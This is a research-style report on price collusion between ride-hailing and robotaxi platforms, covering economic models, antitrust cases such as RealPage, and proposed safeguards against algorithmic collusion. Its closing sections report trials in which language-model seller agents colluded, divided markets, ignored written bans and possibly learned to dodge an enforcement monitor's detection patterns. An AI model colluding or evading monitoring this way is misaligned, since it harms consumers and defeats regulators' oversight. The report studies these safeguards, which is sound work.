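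### Why a merger is a poor stand-in for collusion

A merger and collusion both end price competition, but only a merged company can send the nearest car from either fleet. In Rosaia's model of New York, sharing drivers makes up for nearly half of what riders lose when one company sets all the fares.

*Mergers Between On-Demand Service Platforms* examines this trade-off for platforms with independent drivers. Riders differ in which platform they prefer, and they also care about service quality, which improves when a platform has more drivers and worsens when it has more riders. After a merger, all the drivers serve all the riders, which improves service even if the ratio of drivers to riders stays the same.

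The table uses that paper's formulas, parameter values and units. The paper does not cover collusion, so the middle column comes from solving the same equations for two platforms that set fares and driver pay jointly but keep their drivers separate.

| | Competing | Colluding | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rides worth 14 to riders** | | | |
| Fare | 8.62 | 8.62 | 11.20 |
| Riders' surplus | 37.9 | 37.9 | 49.0 |
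| Drivers' surplus | 8.3 | 8.3 | 14.0 |
| **Rides worth 70 to riders** | | | |
| Fare | 38.92 | 53.20 | 54.40 |
| Riders' surplus | 582 | 225 | 225 |
| Drivers' surplus | 63 | 14 | 14 |

When a ride is worth only 14, each platform serves the roughly one-fifth of potential riders who like it best, and the rest use neither. The platforms have no customers to take from each other, so collusion changes nothing. A merger raises the fare by 30%, but service improves so much that riders' surplus goes up by 29%. Drivers also gain because the merged company raises pay to attract more of them.

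When a ride is worth 70, everybody uses one of the two platforms, which compete hard for riders and drivers. Collusion then reduces riders' surplus by 61%. A merger reduces it by just as much, because the merged company raises its fare enough to cancel out the benefit of better service.

A study of a merger can therefore miss harm that collusion would cause. A merger helps riders less if many drivers already use both apps, because the platforms already share those drivers. *Mergers Between On-Demand Service Platforms* finds that a merger always harms riders when all drivers use both apps and riders value rides highly.

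Companies could also share cars without setting fares together. *Competitive ride-sourcing market with a third-party integrator* models a market with up to 15 platforms. As the number of platforms grew, those operating separately eventually raised their fares slightly because matching riders with cars became harder. Platforms whose cars were pooled by an outside service kept lowering their fares. *Quantifying the uneven efficiency benefits of ridesharing market integration* (2023) proposes dividing the gains from such cooperation according to how much each company contributes to them.

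### When less competition helps riders

In some models, riders can be better off with one platform than with two. Nikzad (2019), in *Thickness and Competition in Ride-Sharing Markets*, shows that this happens when there are too few potential drivers. Two platforms then charge more than a single platform would, and riders' average welfare is lower. With enough potential drivers, competition no longer has this effect.

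Zhang and Nie (2022), in *Inter-platform competition in a regulated ride-hail market with pooling*, found a similar pattern in fares using a model based on Chicago data, in which public transport competes with the platforms. When demand was high and drivers were scarce, two platforms charged slightly more than one. Even then, total welfare, which includes riders, drivers, platforms and the cost of congestion, was highest with two platforms that each had their own drivers. This result may overstate the benefit of competition, because the model treats a second platform as an entirely new way to travel, which exaggerates how many people it attracts.

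These findings are consistent with the proof that two robotaxi firms never charge more than a single firm would, because that proof assumes unlimited cars and ignores waiting times, while the thin-market result depends on a shortage of drivers. The findings also do not justify collusion, because colluding platforms would still divide the scarce drivers between them.

Collusion could be less harmful, or even useful, when every driver works for both platforms at once. Zhang and Nie found that competing platforms then cut pay, because a platform that raises it bears the full cost but shares the extra drivers with its rival. Many drivers leave, and waits become about three times as long as with a single platform or when each platform has its own drivers. At most about 40% of potential drivers' time goes to ride-hailing, compared with about 70% under a single platform. Total welfare is also lower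 than under a single platform, and a minimum wage more than doubles it in most cases.

Two platforms that already share all their drivers could avoid this problem by agreeing to raise pay. Here a merger is a reasonable stand-in for collusion, because it would add no further sharing. But *Mergers Between On-Demand Service Platforms* reaches a conflicting result, that a merger harms riders when all drivers are shared. In its model, sharing already gives riders the full benefit of a large pool of drivers, whereas in Zhang and Nie's model, sharing makes so many drivers leave that the pool shrinks. Few drivers seem to be available on both apps at the same moment, at least in New York, so neither extreme describes that market well.

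In theory, fares can also fall when platforms collude on them but still compete for drivers. Lefouili and Pinho (2020), in *Collusion between two-sided platforms*, study platforms that charge a fee to each of two groups, here taken to be riders and drivers. Let $t$ measure how strongly riders prefer one platform to the other, and $\alpha$ how much they gain from having more drivers on their platform. If both platforms lower the riders' fee by $1, each driver becomes less valuable to them because the riders that driver attracts bring in less money. The platforms then compete less for drivers, and the drivers' fee rises by $\alpha/t$ dollars. When $\alpha$ is larger than $t$, the platforms earn more from drivers than they give up on riders, so they collude on a low fee for riders.

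In ride-hailing, a higher fee for drivers means lower pay, so drivers would bear the cost. This result assumes a fixed number of riders and drivers. Real drivers can quit, which would lengthen waits and limit how much platforms could raise the fee. Collusion on one side of a market does happen, though. Lefouili and Pinho cite evidence that Italian newspapers colluded on cover prices but not on advertising rates.

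They also consider platforms that collude on the fees they charge both groups when one group uses both platforms and the other uses only one. Collusion then raises the fee only for the group that uses one platform. If drivers work for both apps while each rider uses only one, riders would bear the whole cost.

### Drivers, former riders and traffic

Drivers would usually lose more from collusion than these special cases suggest. Nikzad finds that drivers' pay and average welfare are always higher with two competing platforms than with one, even in thin markets where competition leaves riders worse off. In the merger model, collusion on high-value rides cost drivers 78% of their surplus, a larger share than riders lost. Even if platforms colluded only on fares, drivers would have fewer trips.

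Robotaxi fleets have no drivers whose pay collusion could reduce, and collusion between them could help human drivers elsewhere. *Capturing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles in Ride Hailing* (Lian and van Ryzin, 2025) models a market in which a fixed robotaxi fleet and a flexible pool of human drivers serve uncertain demand. In such a market, if robotaxi companies colluded to raise fares, some riders would switch to human drivers, which would limit how far the companies could raise them.

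The riders who give up would disproportionately have low incomes. In the demand formula of Toft and colleagues, a $1 fare increase counts twice as much for a rider who earns half the average wage as for one who earns the average. Going from two operators to one reduced requests in San Francisco by 22% but completed trips by only 8%, because many people who requested a ride at the lower fares never got a car.

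In the illustrative estimate, people who keep riding at higher fares would bear about 96% of the loss in San Francisco, and that money would go to the operators. Riders with poor public transport would be especially exposed to higher fares. Hall cites a discount experiment in Egypt which implies that halving the cost of ride-hailing would benefit consumers by the equivalent of 6.1% of GDP.

Other road users might gain from less traffic, but probably not much. In simulations by Toft and colleagues, one operator made 3% fewer car trips than two in San Francisco, 10% fewer in Washington and 1% more in New York. These totals include passenger trips and empty repositioning trips but not short pickup drives, and they don't measure miles. A merged company could also shorten the pickup drives, whereas colluding companies would reduce traffic only by losing riders. That reduction would be smaller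 if some of those riders then used their own cars.

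## Legal cases, rules and tested safeguards

If two ride platforms used separate pricing agents that learned to keep fares high without communicating, riders would probably have no claim under US price-fixing law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main such law, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a plaintiff has to show an agreement. Article 101 of the EU treaty also covers looser forms of coordination, called concerted practices, but it lets each firm adapt on its own to what its rivals do.

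One practical reason courts require an agreement is that firms in competitive markets also watch and match each other's prices. A judge who found that conduct unlawful would have to order a firm to ignore its rivals or tell it what to charge. The legal scholar Donald Turner made this argument in 1962, and the US Supreme Court has since said that tacit collusion is not in itself unlawful.

### When shared software becomes an agreement

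In a *hub-and-spoke* conspiracy, competitors (the spokes) agree through a common partner (the hub). Each competitor deals only with the hub but understands that the others are taking part. A pricing program that several competitors use could be the hub.

Two US appeals courts have considered cases against hotels that used the same pricing software, and the cases differed mainly in whether the claims relied on pooled data. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled for hotels in Las Vegas. Each hotel had licensed the software separately, and the appeal did not rest on a claim that the software pooled their confidential data. In July 2026 the Third Circuit revived a case against hotels in Atlantic City. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), the plaintiffs alleged that the hotels gave the platform current non-public prices and occupancy, knew that their competitors did the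 same, and nearly always followed its recommendations. The ruling only lets the case continue, and the plaintiffs have not yet had to prove these allegations.

Daniel Glad, a senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, told companies in September 2026 to find out what data go into their pricing tools, where the results go, and whether those tools pool competitors' non-public information. Glad added that a criminal case would still require proof of an agreement beyond a reasonable doubt.

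### The RealPage cases

The lawsuits over RealPage's rental software have been the largest test of these principles. Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and managers in late 2022 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). In October 2025, a first group of 26 companies agreed to pay more than $141 million (Rico, 2025, *America's landlords settle claim they used rent-setting algorithms to gouge consumers nationwide*). Greystar, the largest US landlord, agreed to pay $50 million of this. The companies also promised to stop sharing non-public information with RealPage.

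On October 15, 2026, the court gave final approval to 37 settlements with 41 defendants, worth $359,925,000 in total, according to *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*, a page by Hausfeld, one of the renters' law firms. The settlements cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use RealPage's pricing software at any time from October 2018 to November 2025. Calder-Wang and Kim's monthly estimate implies that tenants overpaid by $1.26 billion in 2019 alone, more than three times the settlement total.

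The settlements did not establish that anyone colluded. According to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the court has not decided who is right, and the settling defendants deny wrongdoing. The site does not list RealPage among the settling defendants. In October 2026, a further settlement was under discussion, and the judge refused to let state attorneys general join the talks, according to Law360's *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks*.

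The federal government sued RealPage separately in August 2024 and proposed a settlement with it in November 2025. The terms listed by the Justice Department include no payment. Instead, RealPage would have to:

- stop using competitors' non-public data when its software calculates a rent;
- train its models only on non-public data that are at least 12 months old;
- remove or redesign features that limit rent cuts or align rents between competitors;
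- accept a court-appointed monitor.

In July 2026, while this settlement was still waiting for the court's approval, the Justice Department proposed another with the landlord Willow Bridge. The *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) bars the company's own software from using any non-public data from outsiders, even for training. But it treats advertised rents as public, including those that a landlord can get only through a paid subscription, and still allows software to use them.

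These remedies therefore address shared data but not independent learning. Calvano and colleagues' agents reached high prices using only the two sellers' past prices, and fares in an app are about as public as advertised rents.

Several states are continuing their own cases. In May 2026 a judge let most of New Jersey's case proceed because the state alleged that all but one of the landlords had largely handed their pricing decisions to RealPage (Koenig, *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims*, 2026). LivCor, another landlord, settled with nine states for $7 million (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026).

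Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that a judge ruled that the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia may seek fines and court orders, but not compensation for residents already covered by the renters' settlements. A judge has cancelled the March 2027 date for the District's jury trial, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*, so a verdict on whether RealPage's customers colluded may be some way off.

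### Two cases about ride-hailing fares

The two best-known price-fixing cases about ride-hailing both concern how one platform sets fares for its own drivers. Neither concerns competition between platforms.

In *Meyer v. Kalanick*, the Uber passenger Spencer Meyer sued Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, in 2015. Uber says its drivers are independent businesses. Meyer argued that independent businesses would normally compete on price, and that the drivers had instead agreed, by accepting Uber's terms, to charge whatever its algorithm set. In 2016 a federal judge in New York let the case continue, finding the claim plausible because each driver joined knowing that the others would charge by the same algorithm.

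In 2017 an appeals court held that Meyer had accepted an arbitration clause when signing up for the app. The dispute therefore went to an arbitrator, and the courts never decided whether Meyer was right. The arbitrator ruled for Uber in 2020, and the judge declined to overturn the decision.

In India, Samir Agrawal made a similar complaint against Uber and its rival Ola. The Competition Commission of India dismissed it in 2018 without a full investigation. It reasoned that a hub-and-spoke cartel requires an agreement among the drivers, and that each driver's separate acceptance of the app's fares did not amount to one. It also noted that Agrawal had not alleged collusion between Uber and Ola through their algorithms, so it did not have to decide whether such collusion would be illegal. An appeal tribunal and then the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in 2020.

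The decisions in the two cases differ on whether drivers who knowingly accept the same algorithm may have an agreement with one another. This question does not arise for a robotaxi company that owns its cars and sets their fares, because the company is a single seller. A case against two robotaxi companies would need evidence of a link between them, such as a shared software supplier that pools their data.

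### Current rules in Europe and the United States

On September 3, 2026, the European Commission adopted guidelines on how dominant firms can break the law by excluding competitors. The guidelines interpret Article 102 of the EU treaty, which forbids the abuse of a dominant position and applies even when firms have no agreement with each other. Several independent firms can hold such a position together if they behave as one, which EU law calls *collective dominance*.

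*Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026), from the AI-assisted news site The Culled Criterion, describes how the guidelines treat pricing algorithms. Algorithms supplied by a platform or another third party can help firms settle on a common price even when their costs or market shares differ, and AI can help each firm check whether the others are sticking to it. A finding of collective dominance also requires a credible deterrent, and rivals and customers too weak to disrupt the arrangement. The prospect of a return to normal competition may be enough of a deterrent. A footnote adds that wider use of algorithms may lead to more findings of collective dominance.

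These conditions closely match the theory of tacit collusion, and two ride platforms could meet them without ever communicating. But dominance is legal, and the guidelines cover only conduct that shuts out competitors. Two platforms might break the rules by jointly blocking a new entrant. To act against high fares alone, the Commission would have to show that the fares were unfairly high, which is a separate kind of abuse and would again require an estimate of the competitive fare.

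Some US states have passed laws about shared pricing software. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, applies to all industries. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy, and coercing someone to adopt its recommendations. The law also makes it easier to get a conspiracy case past the first stage in court.

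New York's law, which took effect in December 2025, covers only rental housing. It targets software that collects rents or similar data from several landlords and recommends what to charge. Landlords can break it without agreeing on anything with each other.

California's law could therefore apply to ride platforms that used the same supplier's algorithm, but not to two platforms that each built their own. A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2024 had the same gap. It would have banned pricing algorithms trained on competitors' non-public data, but Chica and colleagues point out that Q-learning agents that use only public prices would have remained legal.

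Laws on personalized prices govern what a company may do with information about its own customers, so they would not stop two apps from charging everyone the same high fare. Another New York law requires companies to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. It exempts ride-hailing companies that use a rider's location only to calculate a fare from distance and time. Maryland has gone further with a ban aimed at grocery prices. The Business Index's *Why 24 US States Want to Ban the Algorithms Setting Your Prices* (2026) reports that the ban was in force by October 2026 and that 24 states were considering further laws.

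### Steering buyers to cheaper sellers

Since the law mostly leaves independent algorithms alone, economists have looked for ways to make collusion less profitable. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies what the owner of an online marketplace can do about collusion by choosing which sellers customers see.

Under the simplest rule, the marketplace shows customers only the cheapest offers. In the worked market, if it shows only the cheaper product and the sellers compete, the price falls from 1.473 to the cost of 1. Consumer surplus rises by about 40%, even though customers can no longer choose between two products.

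The simple rule leaves consumers worse off if the sellers still manage to collude. The sellers would charge 1.80 and share the sales. Undercutting would double a seller's profit for one period, but the threat of a permanent price war would deter any seller with a discount factor above 0.50, compared with 0.39 without the rule. Consumer surplus would be 0.29, lower than the 0.33 under full collusion with both products on display, because the lower price does not make up for the lost choice.

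Johnson and co-authors therefore also tested a rule that depends on past prices. Under this rule, a seller that wins the prominent place by cutting its price has an advantage in keeping that place, as long as it does not raise the price again. A rival can no longer punish the cut just by matching it. In theory, such rules can help customers even when sellers are extremely patient and want to collude. In simulations with Q-learning sellers, rules that used past behaviour disrupted high prices, and Johnson and co-authors conclude that simpler, neutral rules may not be enough. The marketplace can also gain from such a rule, so it may have a reason to adopt one voluntarily.

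Uber and Lyft do not sell rides through a shared marketplace, and Chica and colleagues note that this approach does not carry over to competing platforms. The closest substitute would be an app that shows both companies' fares and lists the better offer first. It would have to rank offers by waiting time as well as fare, or it would favour a cheap platform with few cars. Uber's terms prohibit such comparisons, so a city or state would probably have to require platforms to share their fares. The app would also need many users, because a steering rule has little effect while most riders open only one app.

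### Penalties inside the algorithm

Chica and colleagues propose changing how a pricing agent learns. When the agent updates its table, the software subtracts a penalty if its price was above the market average:

$$\text{penalty}=\rho\left[\max(p_b-\bar p_b,\,0)+\max(p_s-\bar p_s,\,0)\right]$$

Here $p_b$ and $p_s$ are the platform's prices for its two groups of users, such as riders and drivers, and $\bar p_b$ and $\bar p_s$ are the averages of these prices over both platforms. The size of the penalty is set by $\rho$. The platform's agent learns as though high prices were less profitable, but the platform pays no money.

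In tests on two markets with strong network effects, the penalty reduced the collusion index from above 0.7 to about 0.3, the level without network effects. This required a penalty $\rho$ of about 0.2 in one market and 0.3 in the other. Larger penalties could push profits below the competitive level.

The formula has an obvious gap. It penalizes only the more expensive platform, so two platforms that charge the same high fare incur no penalty. It probably works in the simulations because an agent that raises its price first is penalized, which makes prices less likely to climb. Agents that started at a shared high fare would not be penalized.

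The penalty could apply to two ride platforms because it does not require a marketplace. Chica and colleagues say it can work only if regulators enforce it, since each firm would rather leave it out. A regulator would have to inspect the platforms' code and choose $\rho$ for each market. The penalty would also fall on a platform that charged more because its cars arrived sooner.

### Auditing a seller's regret

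An audit could check a seller's results without reading its code. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a statistical test of a seller's regret, the profit it missed given its rivals' prices. The test uses data the seller's algorithm collects. A seller passes if its prices were close to the best available response to market conditions, and the seller is responsible for keeping enough data to show this.

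Two sellers that both charge 1.925 in the worked market would fail the audit, because each has a regret equal to 22% of its profit. The audit would catch both tacit collusion and many learning errors, so the regulator would not have to work out which caused the high price.

A regulator rarely knows a seller's costs, so a seller could pass an audit by exaggerating them. If each unit cost 1.53 instead of 1, a price of 1.925 would be the best response to a rival charging the same. A seller charging that price could therefore pass by exaggerating its cost by about half. The auditor needs independent evidence on costs, or at least a believable upper limit.

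The effect of such audits on real prices is unknown. Maiti and colleagues' results for identical goods suggest that it could be large if both sellers pass and the audit uses swap regret, the stricter measure.

Regret audits seem better suited than steering rules to two rival ride platforms, because they don't require a marketplace. New York already collects a record of every trip, but an auditor would also need to know which fares riders saw and declined, what drivers were paid, and how many cars were free. Regret is harder to calculate for rides than for ordinary goods, because a fare cut now can leave cars in the wrong district an hour later. Legislators would have to make failing the audit an offence, since keeping fares high independently is not illegal today.

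### Trials with language-model sellers

Garra tested three safeguards on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in the worked market. One was a warning in the agents' instructions that the market was being monitored. Another was a penalty deducted from a seller's profit. It was modelled on antitrust damages and grew with the seller's accumulated overcharges and the estimated chance that a regulator would detect them. The agents saw only their reduced profits and did not know about the penalty. The last safeguard was a third seller that charged random prices around 1.47.

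Each safeguard had seven runs with each of Fish and colleagues' two versions of the instructions. The first version, which warns against undermining profitability, had led to the higher prices:

| Safeguard | Average price, first version | Average price, second version | First-version runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 1.398 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 1.453 | 6 of 7 |
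| Damages penalty | 1.508 | 1.432 | 3 of 7 |
| Random third seller | 1.325 | 1.290 | 0 of 7 |

The competitive price is 1.473 with two sellers and about 1.38 with the random third seller. The damages penalty brought prices close to the competitive level while taking less than 5% of the sellers' gross profit on average. Adding the third seller lowered prices the most, but part of that drop is ordinary competition from an extra product. With only seven runs per cell, the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

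To impose the damages penalty, a regulator would need to know both the competitive price and the joint-profit price. Garra could compute these from the demand formula, but nobody has reliable figures for them in ride markets. Adding a competitor requires less information. A city could license another robotaxi operator or run its own service, though adding a real operator costs far more than adding a simulated seller.

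*Institutional AI* tested public rules with automatic enforcement. Two language-model sellers chose how much to make of each of two products, and could collude by each taking over one product. The study did 90 runs each with no rules, with a ban on collusion written into the sellers' instructions, and with enforced penalties. In the runs with penalties, a program checked for signs of collusion, such as one seller dominating a product. It issued a warning first, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally a temporary suspension.

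| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe market division | 50% of runs | 44% | 6% |
| Strong or severe market division | 71% of runs | 69% | 24% |

The written ban made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents divided the market more with it than without it. Garra's warning worked somewhat better, but in both trials agents responded more to lost profit than to the ban or the warning. A ride platform could easily add a sentence about fair competition to its agent's instructions, but these results give little reason to rely on it.

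The enforcement program had to intervene often, acting in 81 of the 90 runs and issuing 427 fines, nearly five per run. It also looked for some of the same patterns the study used to measure collusion, so the sellers may have learned to avoid those patterns while still restricting output. The study did not report prices as a main result.

The paper also gives a rule for how large penalties must be. The chance of a penalty times its size must at least equal the extra profit from colluding. In the example market, full collusion adds 0.115 per period to each seller's profit. If a regulator catches collusion in one period out of ten, the penalty must be at least 1.15, which is more than a seller earns in three periods of full collusion.

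A city could monitor robotaxis this way without a marketplace and without knowing the competitive fare. It would need data on each operator's trips and idle cars by district, and could investigate if two fleets withdrew from each other's areas. It would have to allow for innocent explanations, such as the location of a depot. The monitoring would not flag two fleets that served the same districts at the same high fares.
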